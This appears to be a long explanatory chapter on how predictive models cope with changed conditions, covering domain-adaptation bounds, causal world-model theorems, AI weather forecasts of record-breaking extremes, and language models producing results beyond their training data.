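The last term, λ, is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve. If the same readings mean illness in one hospital and health in another, no single rule does well in both, so λ is large.

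The proof compares h with that best single rule, h*. Where h is used, it can be wrong only when h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often there than in the source, where they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding these amounts gives the formula.

A developer can estimate the distance without any labels from the place of use. She mixes old cases with an equal number of new ones and trains a classifier to tell which are which. If the best classifier of the right type is correct 60% of the time, ½d is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Finding the best one is usually impractical, so she is likely to underestimate the distance. With a held-out error of 5% and a λ of 7%, the limit would be 32%. But she can't measure λ without labels from the place of use, so she has to assume a value. When the new virus reached the imaginary hospital, patients' readings looked the same as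 before, so d was zero and λ accounted for all the damage.

The limit can also be far too high. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's almost perfectly, so ½d between them is close to 1 and the formula allows an error rate of 100%. But a network that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH images alone did only somewhat worse at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, with an AUROC of 0.695 instead of 0.750. Most differences between the two hospitals' images had little effect on its predictions.

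*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can guarantee success by assuming only a small distance and an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes, with nothing assumed about λ. Its counterexample can be put in terms of a blood test that gives results in thousandths and a model that can learn only a cut-off. All the training patients have odd results (0.001, 0.003 and so on) and are well. All the patients in the place of use have even results and are ill. Each result means the same everywhere, so the relation is unchanged, and both groups are spread evenly over the same range, so the distance is tiny. The model learns that everyone is well, and it is then wrong about practically every patient in the place of use.

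Nobody expects a real blood test to behave like that, but this expectation comes from knowledge about blood, which is in neither the training labels nor the new patients' readings. The same proof applies to methods that reweight the old cases to resemble the new ones. Reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another, and the developer's data may look identical in both.

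### Why coping with change takes a causal model

The missing knowledge is usually about causes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of decisions, any agent that copes with enough kinds of change must have learned a causal model. A causal model describes which factors produce which others.

Such a model consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and a set of probabilities P(vᵢ | paᵢ), each the chance that a variable takes the value vᵢ given the values paᵢ of its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of any combination of values. To find the effect of setting a variable to a value, a user of the model replaces that variable's probabilities and keeps the rest. Ordinary statistics don't allow this calculation. For example, a table of past readings shows that a low barometer goes with storms,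 but not that pushing the needle down by hand has no effect on the weather.

Write σ for a shift in conditions and δ for the agent's regret, which is the amount by which its average result falls short of the best possible one under that shift. Suppose that the regret is at most δ for every shift in a large set. Then someone who knew the agent's policy under each σ could use it to reconstruct a causal model P′ that satisfies

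|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable that affects the outcome. The error limit γ is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. A perfect agent's choices therefore determine the causal model exactly. From a nearly perfect agent's choices, one can recover an approximation, which may lack some of the weaker arrows.

In a small example of this reconstruction, an agent predicts whether a patient has a fever and scores a point if it is right. An observer wants to find out how often infection leads to fever, using only the agent's predictions. He tells the agent that somebody will infect the patient with probability q and otherwise give the patient a drug that prevents any fever. The agent should predict no fever when q is 0, and it predicts fever when q is 1, so it switches somewhere in between. An optimal agent switches where the overall chance of fever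 is one half, so a switch at q = 0.625 means that infection leads to fever in 0.5/0.625 = 80% of patients.

The observer then does the same for patients who are protected from infection, this time mixing in a drug that always causes fever. If the agent switches from predicting fever to predicting none at q = 0.556, the share of uninfected patients without a fever is 0.5/0.556, or 90%. Infecting patients instead of protecting them therefore raises the fever rate from 10% to 80%, so the observer can infer from the agent's choices that infection causes fever. An agent with some regret might switch anywhere between 0.60 and 0.65 in the first experiment, in which case the observer could only place the 80% figure between 77% and 83%. The full proof applies this method first to the direct causes of the outcome and then works back to their causes.

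The theorem assumes that the shifts include changes to every variable that affects the outcome, even variables the agent can't see, and random mixtures of such changes. It also assumes that no single decision is best in all conditions, because if one were, an agent could ignore the conditions. The decision must not influence the facts that determine the outcome, so the theorem covers diagnosing a fever but not treating it. A follow-up cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends the theorem to decisions that influence those facts. The theorem has exceptions where the numbers happen to balance exactly, but these make up a vanishing share of all possible cases. The agent is assumed to know which shift has occurred. That makes its task easier, so an agent that copes with shifts it isn't told about needs at least as much knowledge.

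No real system copes with all of these shifts, so the theorem describes an ideal. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model. "Learned" means only that a program's choices carry the same information as a graph, so the program need not contain anything resembling one. The theorem still sets a demanding standard. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To judge these patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor, or a program doing the same job, must have learned how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

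Researchers already knew the converse for exact models, and Richens and Everitt extended it to approximate ones. An agent whose causal model includes all the common causes can work out the best decision under any of these shifts, without records from the new conditions. If the probabilities in the model are slightly wrong, the regret grows only in proportion to the errors.

None of this explains where the causal model comes from. Records may show precisely how often a disease and a symptom occur together, but those frequencies are usually compatible with either one causing the other. Developers can add assumptions, ask experts, or use data in which somebody deliberately changed something. The last option seems powerful. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models* compared models that had the correct causal graph with models that did not, using matched training data. The graph made no direct difference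 to their error under new conditions when the models could observe everything, but it did help when part of the scene was hidden. With the right data, then, a program may not need an expert's causal diagram, but the diagram becomes more valuable when the observations leave things out, as the imaginary hospital's form does.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) combines its own results with Richens and Everitt's theorem and concludes that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. If a hospital successfully adapts a triage model to a new task on its own wards, that success therefore does not show that the model would work for another hospital's patients.

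### What an observer can predict

A buyer usually can't inspect an AI system's causal model and has to judge the system by its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out the limits of this approach. They imagine a medical AI that has an exact model of how each treatment turns out in its current patients. An observer with complete records of the AI's decisions and their results wants to predict which treatment it will choose under new conditions.

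In their example there are two treatments, which can go by the names A and B, and five equally common kinds of patient.

| | High blood pressure (two kinds) | Normal blood pressure (three kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Do well on treatment A | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Do well on treatment B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |

Now suppose all the patients start taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the high level. The records contain no data on how the three kinds with normal pressure would respond to A or B at high pressure. One causal model that fits the table implies that A would help one of the five kinds and B would help four. Another, which fits equally well, implies that A would help four and B two. An AI that had learned the first model would choose B and one that had learned the second would choose A, but the observer can't tell which model the AI has learned.

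Bellot and colleagues express this as the gap between the AI's expected outcomes for the two treatments, where outcomes range from 0 to 1. The observer can rule out A only if the gap in favour of B is above zero in every causal model that fits the records. In the example, that gap could be as low as −0.4, and the gap in favour of A could be as low as −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

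If the observer knows that something about the patients' blood pressure will change but has no idea what, the lowest possible gap is always −1, so he can't rule out any decision. Knowing more about the change helps, but may not help enough. In another version of the example, doctors have used the AI mainly for young patients, 40% of whom had high blood pressure, and are considering using it for older patients, 90% of whom have it. The observer knows the 90% figure, but the calculated lower limits on the gap are −0.55 and −1, which still leave both treatments possible. These limits are not the tightest possible, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

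The result is about predicting the AI's choices, and an unpredictable choice can still be a good one. It applies only to an observer who relies on the AI's behaviour. Watching the AI in several different environments narrows the range of choices it might make, as does knowing part of the causal structure. A hospital can use an AI's spotless record elsewhere to predict its choices only if someone can also describe how the new patients differ.

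### When the world is larger than any model

Some researchers argue that a complete model is impossible in principle. The argument draws partly on *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage observed that to decide anything, people reason about a "small world" that leaves out most of the distinctions in the real one. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is deciding whether to add a sixth. The cook considers only whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. Savage could offer no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice depended on judgment and experience.

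A newer source of the argument is the big world hypothesis, which the AI researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed in 2024. It holds that the world is bigger than any agent that has to act in it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that this would remain true of any computer, however powerful, because an agent is part of its environment and the whole necessarily has a greater capacity than any part inside it.

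1. A decision model runs on a computer, which is part of the world.
2. The world can therefore be in more states than the model can represent.
3. So the model treats some situations that differ as if they were the same.
4. Some of the differences it ignores will affect which decision is right.
5. So no model makes the right decision in every situation.

The argument is hard to dispute up to the point that a model must ignore some differences between situations. That part also applies to human experts, whose brains are part of the world too. But however large the world is, an ignored difference may not affect the decision. A thermostat measures only temperature, so it treats very different rooms alike, and it still keeps them warm. It is safe to assume that some ignored difference will matter for a model that is supposed to make every decision anyone might face, but anyone who claims this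 about a model with one stated job has to show which difference matters.

A defender of the argument can answer that nobody can list the relevant differences in advance, as McCarthy's rowboat illustrates. That is a serious objection, but it is about what people know, and it would apply equally in a tiny world that its inhabitants understood badly.

The theorems about causal models strengthen the case for completeness relative to a purpose. No hospital could record all of the billion or so combinations of thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient. But if each fact has at most three direct causes among the others, those causes can combine in at most eight ways, so the whole causal model needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 probabilities. If these probabilities are correct, they give the chance of every combination, including those that have never occurred.

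Causal models can also predict what happens when conditions change. If 10% of patients are infected, and fever affects 80% of infected patients and 10% of the rest, 17% of all patients have a fever. If an outbreak raises the infected share to 60%, the same model predicts fever in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of patients, even if the hospital has never had a share that high. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* applies this idea to a series of decisions by an agent with an incomplete view of the situation. It treats each shift as an intervention on a causal model, so a developer can evaluate a policy under specified shifts before they happen.

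The 240 numbers can replace a billion combinations only if the model's arrows are right. Where several causes act together, the model also needs a number for their joint effect. For rain and roadworks, that number has to come from drives that include both or from someone who understands road paint.

The model also has to include the relevant factors. Richens and Everitt's analysis leaves out changes that add new variables, and the reply to the big-world argument has to leave them out too. A good causal model of coughs built in 2018 could have covered a flu season ten times worse than any on record, but it would have had no variable for COVID-19.

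## Weather forecasts for extremes absent from the training data

A weather forecast uses the same variables every year, such as pressure, temperature, wind and moisture. Extreme weather pushes their values, or their combinations, beyond anything on record, but it doesn't add a variable the way COVID-19 did. Forecasts also don't change the weather, and observers record the weather whether or not the forecast was right, so forecasters avoid the problem of selective labels. Most usefully, researchers can delete one kind of weather from the training data, retrain the model and see what it can no longer predict, which they can't do as cleanly with patients or borrowers.

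Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion step by step. AI weather models learn from records, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI model takes in the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and uses that prediction as the next starting point. This works extremely well on ordinary weather. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

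### Removing the strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model can predict storms stronger than any in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they retrained Nvidia's FourCastNet on five training sets made from global ERA5 snapshots for 1979 to 2015. They decided what to delete from the data based on the pressure at the centre of tropical cyclones, which is lower in stronger storms.

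| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the total |
| Random removal | The same number of snapshots, chosen at random from those without a strong storm |
| No strong Pacific storms | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
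| No strong Atlantic storms | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The 988 hPa limit removes roughly the storms in Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. The researchers trained five models on each of the five training sets, 25 in all, giving each model different random starting weights. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions, so every training set produced 255 forecasts per storm.

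Hurricane Lee, in 2023, was one of the 20. Its winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day. The models trained on the full data predicted this rise about a day later than it happened, but almost all of their 255 forecasts showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong storms predicted, in all 255 forecasts, that Lee would start to weaken at once and then slowly regain strength, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

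The results for the other storms were similar. When a forecast began before the storm had reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms did reasonably well for about a day, but then the predicted strengthening almost stopped near the limit of their training data. When a forecast began with the storm already past that limit, they predicted that it would weaken towards pressures within their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

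Neither the forecasts nor the usual test scores revealed the error. Five separately trained copies of the model all predicted that Lee would be a moderate storm, so a check for disagreement between copies (one of several ways to raise a warning) would probably have missed it. The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms, and they even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well.

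The models trained without the storm snapshots did worse because of the weather in those snapshots, not because they had less data. Each snapshot covers the whole globe, so removing a typhoon also removes that day's weather everywhere else, and these models lost a quarter of their snapshots. The models with random removal lost just as many, spread over the seasons in the same way, but they predicted the Category 5 storms about as well as the models with full data.

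The reduced data still included very low pressure, because the researchers had left in non-tropical winter storms, whose pressure often falls below 988 hPa. Those storms didn't help, apparently because they work differently from tropical cyclones. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm gets its energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and can have very low pressure and only light winds at the same spot. A developer who checked the range of each variable separately would have found nothing missing.

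Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong Pacific storms predicted that every Pacific test storm would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, and for 3 of the 13 storms they were about as good as models trained on the full data. Models trained without strong Atlantic storms also did much better in the Atlantic than models trained without any strong storms. They were still worse than the models trained on the full data, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The benefit from another ocean's storms surprised the researchers, since the inputs implicitly reveal the location and a model could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

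None of the models seems to have learned the physics properly. In a real cyclone, the pull of the low pressure roughly balances the forces that come from the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, and the models that predicted strong storms well broke it about as badly as the ones that failed. Good forecasts of familiar storms evidently don't require the law. (The causal-model theorem demands that kind of knowledge only from a system that copes with changed conditions.)

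The experiment covers one type of weather and one model, FourCastNet, which was among the first of its kind. Retraining it 25 times was practical because each run took only about a week on four graphics processors. Newer models need far more computing power to train. Sun and colleagues expect the same failure in them because they learn in basically the same way, but this is an inference, and most of the later evidence comes from a different kind of test.

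### The dispute over records

Instead of removing extremes from the training data, researchers can test models on records set after the data ends. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month, then collected every case on land in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, though a single event often set records in neighbouring cells.

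Across all weather conditions, most of the AI models tested beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if their predictions had a soft cap at each location.

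That resembles FourCastNet's failure, but it could have another cause. All the AI models in the comparison were deterministic, meaning they give one forecast instead of a range. Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and a model has correctly narrowed tomorrow's temperature to ten equally likely outcomes, nine of 38°C and one of 42°C. Training that penalises squared error teaches the model to forecast the average, 38.4°C, which is 3.6°C too low whenever the record is broken. If the rare outcome were 44°C, the average would be 38.6°C and the error 5.4°C. Even though the model has the odds exactly right, anyone who checks only the record-breaking days will find that it underpredicts them, and by more when the record is broken by more.

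*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) both make this objection. It is right about the AI models, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. A physics run picked at random from the same ten outcomes would also average 38.4°C on the days when the record fell, so HRES must have had some other advantage. Its forecasts may have contained more information about the coming record, or it may have benefited from its finer grid or from the choice of data used to check it.

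Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the models' ranking. However, Zhang and colleagues had also checked versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same ECMWF data as HRES, and HRES still performed better. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts and found that GraphCast and FuXi usually carried more information about extremes than HRES, including at record thresholds. A deterministic forecast can therefore look too mild and still be a good guide to when a record is likely.

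A more direct solution is to compare ensembles, sets of forecasts representing the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, for heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction for its past errors. The last two columns below are for forecasts three days ahead.

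| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

A forecast can improve its figure in the first column by predicting extreme heat too often. The corrected physics ensemble misses as few records as the AI models do, partly because it forecasts too many, with only 72 records occurring for every 100 forecast. The Brier score penalizes false alarms as well as misses, because it is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). The AI ensembles had better Brier scores than both versions of the physics ensemble.

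Even for weather, though, it isn't always clear what happened. ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The table scores forecasts against the operational analysis, which the AI models in it were trained on along with ERA5. Against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble was better at some lead times. Against temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen missed 50–52% of station records entirely, while the physics ensemble missed 62–63%.

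The AI's training data may also have already included temperatures as extreme as some of these records. Wessel and colleagues counted anything hotter than the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. If a town exceeded that maximum in 2019 and did so again by slightly less in 2022, the 2022 heat counts as a record even though the training data included a hotter day. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble, mainly checking the forecasts against ERA5. The AI ensembles were better for heat and cold at almost every lead time, and their advantage for heat grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. Their advantage for wind shrank for more extreme records and at longer lead times.

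The November 2026 review by Messori and colleagues still concludes that physics-based models are better for record-breaking events. Only a handful of the 73 journal articles it covers deal with records, and nearly all of those tested deterministic models. The review excluded preprints, including the October results on ensembles. For heat, this newer evidence is stronger because it compares the same kind of forecast from AI and physics-based models.

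### Why cyclone winds are still too weak

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. The best AI ensemble was FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. It forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 that had enough forecasts to score. But its peak winds were too weak, while those of ECMWF's ensemble were within 10% of the reference on average.

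A model can easily forecast a cyclone's track well and its intensity poorly. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare even when the storm is. This is also why the FourCastNet models trained without strong storms could still predict where one would go. Peak winds, however, depend on what happens in a small area near the centre.

Unlike the model in the removed-storms experiment, FGN was trained on strong cyclones, yet its winds were still too weak. ERA5 understates the winds of strong cyclones, and FGN's storms were about as strong as ERA5's, even though FGN's developers had fine-tuned it on better data. Chalumeau and colleagues note that this resemblance doesn't prove where the bias came from. If it came from ERA5, the data contained the right situations with the wrong values, and adding more storms from ERA5 would not help. FGN's storms were otherwise fairly realistic,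 with a rank correlation between wind and pressure of −0.83, against −0.88 in the reference data.

### New in one place, familiar in another

AI models did well on heat beyond the record, while FourCastNet failed badly on strong storms after researchers removed such storms from its training data. Much of the apparent conflict arises because both heat studies define records separately for each place and calendar month. Even in a stable climate, a given month would have a 1 in 40 chance of beating the same month in all of the previous 39 years, and warming makes this more likely. A temperature that breaks a town's record for May may be normal there in July, or normal in May a few hundred kilometres to the south. The storms removed from FourCastNet's data had no such counterpart anywhere in the data that remained.

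On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. The ERA5 reanalysis shows a peak of 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square around the city. The highest value for that area in any of the AI models' training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm. FuXi got the timing and place right but predicted less than 33 mm.

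*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data for that region. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker storms near Dubai and infers what a stronger one would be like. In translocation, it learns from equally strong storms elsewhere and applies what it learned to Dubai. The training data contained many storms of the same type as Dubai's, in the same band of latitudes, with as much rain or more. Around Dubai, the southerly wind and the humidity each had precedents, but together they carried more moisture north than local records had ever shown. This combination had occurred elsewhere.

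The researchers found evidence for translocation and none for extrapolation. They found that the regions influencing the forecast for Dubai stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, which shows only that the models could have used distant storms. Fine-tuning a model on altered data supported the same conclusion. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms would have been a better test, but it was too expensive, so the evidence is weaker than it is for FourCastNet. Similar storms elsewhere are also not enough by themselves, since FuXi had them in its training data too.

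The results are compatible. Zhang's and Wessel's teams disagree about the same kind of record, so similar events in distant places can't explain the disagreement. The type of forecast and the reference data probably do. The gap between the heat records and the removed storms comes mostly from whether the training data contained anything similar. Temperature is also easier to predict than a cyclone's core because it varies smoothly from place to place. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation. Testing for one would require removing the strong storms from the training data of a modern ensemble model, as Sun's team did with FourCastNet.

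For a developer, this means that data from elsewhere can sometimes fill a gap in local records. A hospital that has never treated a heart attack in a patient under 30 may still have a usable model if other hospitals' records include such patients and the illness works the same way in both places. The mid-latitude storms show that a match on one obvious measure isn't enough, because their pressures matched but their winds followed a different pattern.

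### Making the missing storms

Developers can try to create examples of the extremes that the training data lacks. KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, lists adding simulated extremes to the training data among the remedies Zhang's team proposes. The difficulty is producing extremes that could really happen.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from real hurricanes that had stayed out at sea. They chose the destination based on Hurricane Sandy, which turned unusually to the west in 2012 and struck the east coast of the United States. Hurricane Fiona went north to Canada in 2022, and they wanted to find the smallest change to the weather two days earlier that would have sent it to the US coast as a severe storm.

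They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections and allows a computer to calculate how each detail of the starting weather affects the forecast. The method repeats four steps:

1. Run the forecast from the current version of the starting weather.
2. Give it a penalty for missing the target (very low pressure on the coast), for altering the starting weather and for adding short-lived noise.
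3. Work backwards to find which small changes to the starting weather would reduce the penalty most.
4. Make those changes and run the forecast again.

After 1,000 rounds, the altered Fiona turned west and reached the coast with a pressure of 919 hPa, compared with Sandy's minimum of 940 hPa. The biggest changes were to a trough in the jet stream that the hurricane later merged with, rather than to the hurricane itself. The same method turned four other hurricanes into storms with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

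The method doesn't give the probability of these storms. The researchers also made 1,000 random changes of about the same size to the starting weather, and none produced anything like the altered Fiona. The storm's strength also depends on the penalty they chose for altering the starting weather. When they made the penalty five times larger, they got 940 hPa, and when they removed it, 896 hPa. A developer who adds a thousand such storms to a training set gives the model examples of what can happen but misrepresents how often it does.

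The simulated storms are also only as realistic as the model that produced them. The version of NeuralGCM used for the search divides the world into cells about 300 km wide at the equator, so it can't represent a hurricane's core. For most of the two days, it put the real Fiona's pressure at about 985 to 990 hPa, when the true figure was around 930 to 935. Finer versions of the model, started from the same altered weather, produced a similar storm with a pressure of 927 to 929 hPa. This is encouraging, but they are versions of one model and could share its mistakes, and none resolves the core properly. Hakim and Agrawal leave it to later work to test whether an AI model would learn anything useful from such storms.

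Another method does provide probabilities. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) ran 400 simulations of a summer in a simple physics-based climate model. At intervals, a fast AI model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave. The researchers copied those, stopped some of the others, and adjusted how much each remaining simulation counted (if one became two, each copy counted half as much). They could then estimate the frequency of heatwaves that occur once in tens of thousands of years, with as little as a hundredth of the usual computing. When the AI model simulated the summers by itself, it got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves that occur every few decades.

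Those probabilities describe the climate model's simulated climate. Their accuracy for France and the American Midwest, the two regions in the study, depends on how well the model represents those regions, which the study didn't test.

A purely learned generator can sometimes go beyond its data too. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model trained on rainfall records from which the researchers had withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first rain of each withheld storm, StormGen produced many storms in the range of length and intensity that was absent from its training data. But the researchers had instructed StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that one was coming. The boundary of the withheld range also depended on combinations of length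 and intensity, and combining the two after training on long storms and intense storms separately may be easier for a model than reaching an intensity absent from its training data.

The equations of atmospheric motion still hold when weather breaks records, so a physics-based model can generate cases that nobody has observed, even if its grid is too coarse to get every detail right. Most developers of decision models lack this advantage. A bank, for example, has no such equations for calculating whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

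## Whether very broad training data close the gaps in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from much broader data than a bank's records of its borrowers or a hospital's records of its patients. Developers first train them to predict what comes next in a large share of all public text, then train them further on answers that doctors, lawyers and other experts are paid to write. Data this broad may seem to close the gaps.

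Suppose a woman asks a chatbot at midnight whether her headache can wait until morning. A good answer requires a general method for telling dangerous headaches from harmless ones, recorded facts such as which nearby clinic is open, and facts about her case such as whether the pain came on within seconds. Broad training data help a great deal with the method, less with recorded facts, and hardly at all with facts about her that she hasn't typed.

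### Proofs that no training text contained

The best evidence for the claim comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

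*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 results at once in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two proofs.

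No training text contained these proofs, because nobody had found them. The Navier–Stokes case is a little less clear, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof of that conjecture uses a completely new construction. A model that could only repeat its training examples would not have produced such a construction.

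### How checking replaces recorded examples

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. An AI system can use such a checker to learn things that nobody has recorded:

1. The model proposes a proof, or one step of a proof.
2. The checker accepts it or reports an error.
3. The model revises the attempt or starts again.
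4. During training, the developer rewards accepted attempts, which makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

If a model finds a correct proof in 1 of 1,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5000). Without a checker, the developer would have about five correct proofs among the 5,000 and no quick way to find them.

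In effect, the checker supplies a ground-truth label for any attempt, however unusual. Its labels aren't affected by fatigue, and they don't depend on an earlier decision to let an outcome happen or on an expert who understands the answer. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) tested this kind of training on a small artificial task. The researchers trained a model on problems that took at most four steps and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It then solved problems that took up to eleven steps. The training data still had to include enough easy problems, because a model that never answers correctly gets no reward to learn from.

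This works because a mathematical problem contains everything that bears on its answer, unlike the imaginary hospital's form, which left out the grey skin. A wrong attempt also uses only computing time, whereas a doctor can't send the woman with the headache home 5,000 times and keep the attempt that turned out well.

### Small models and new combinations

A year before these proofs, several experiments had suggested that language models' reasoning depended closely on their training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE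 becomes PPLEA.

The models practised three of the four possible two-step tasks: replace then replace, replace then move, and move then replace. They got 100% of new strings right on those tasks, but 0.01% on the fourth, move then move. There they wrote the first step correctly and then went wrong, apparently because they treated the task like one they had practised. Every training task that began with a move ended with a replacement, so a model that always replaced letters after a first move would have fitted the training data perfectly.

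Another test used two operations that give the same result in either order. Models that had practised only one order always answered tasks in the other order correctly, but their written steps were always wrong.

These experiments show that a model can write out plausible steps without having learned a general method. The training data were deliberately narrow, so the experiments don't settle what happens with very broad data. A model trained on only three kinds of task can learn rules that happen to fit those tasks but that thousands of kinds would contradict. The models also quickly learned the missing task when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of their further training.

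A weaker objection is that most of the models were small, with between 62,000 and 3 billion adjustable numbers. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they gave two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion, further training on the same kind of puzzle. This suggests that broad training can't always make up for narrow training later. The researchers also proved an upper limit on the error when the test data differ from the training data, but as with the limit that Ben-David and colleagues proved, the actual error may be lower.

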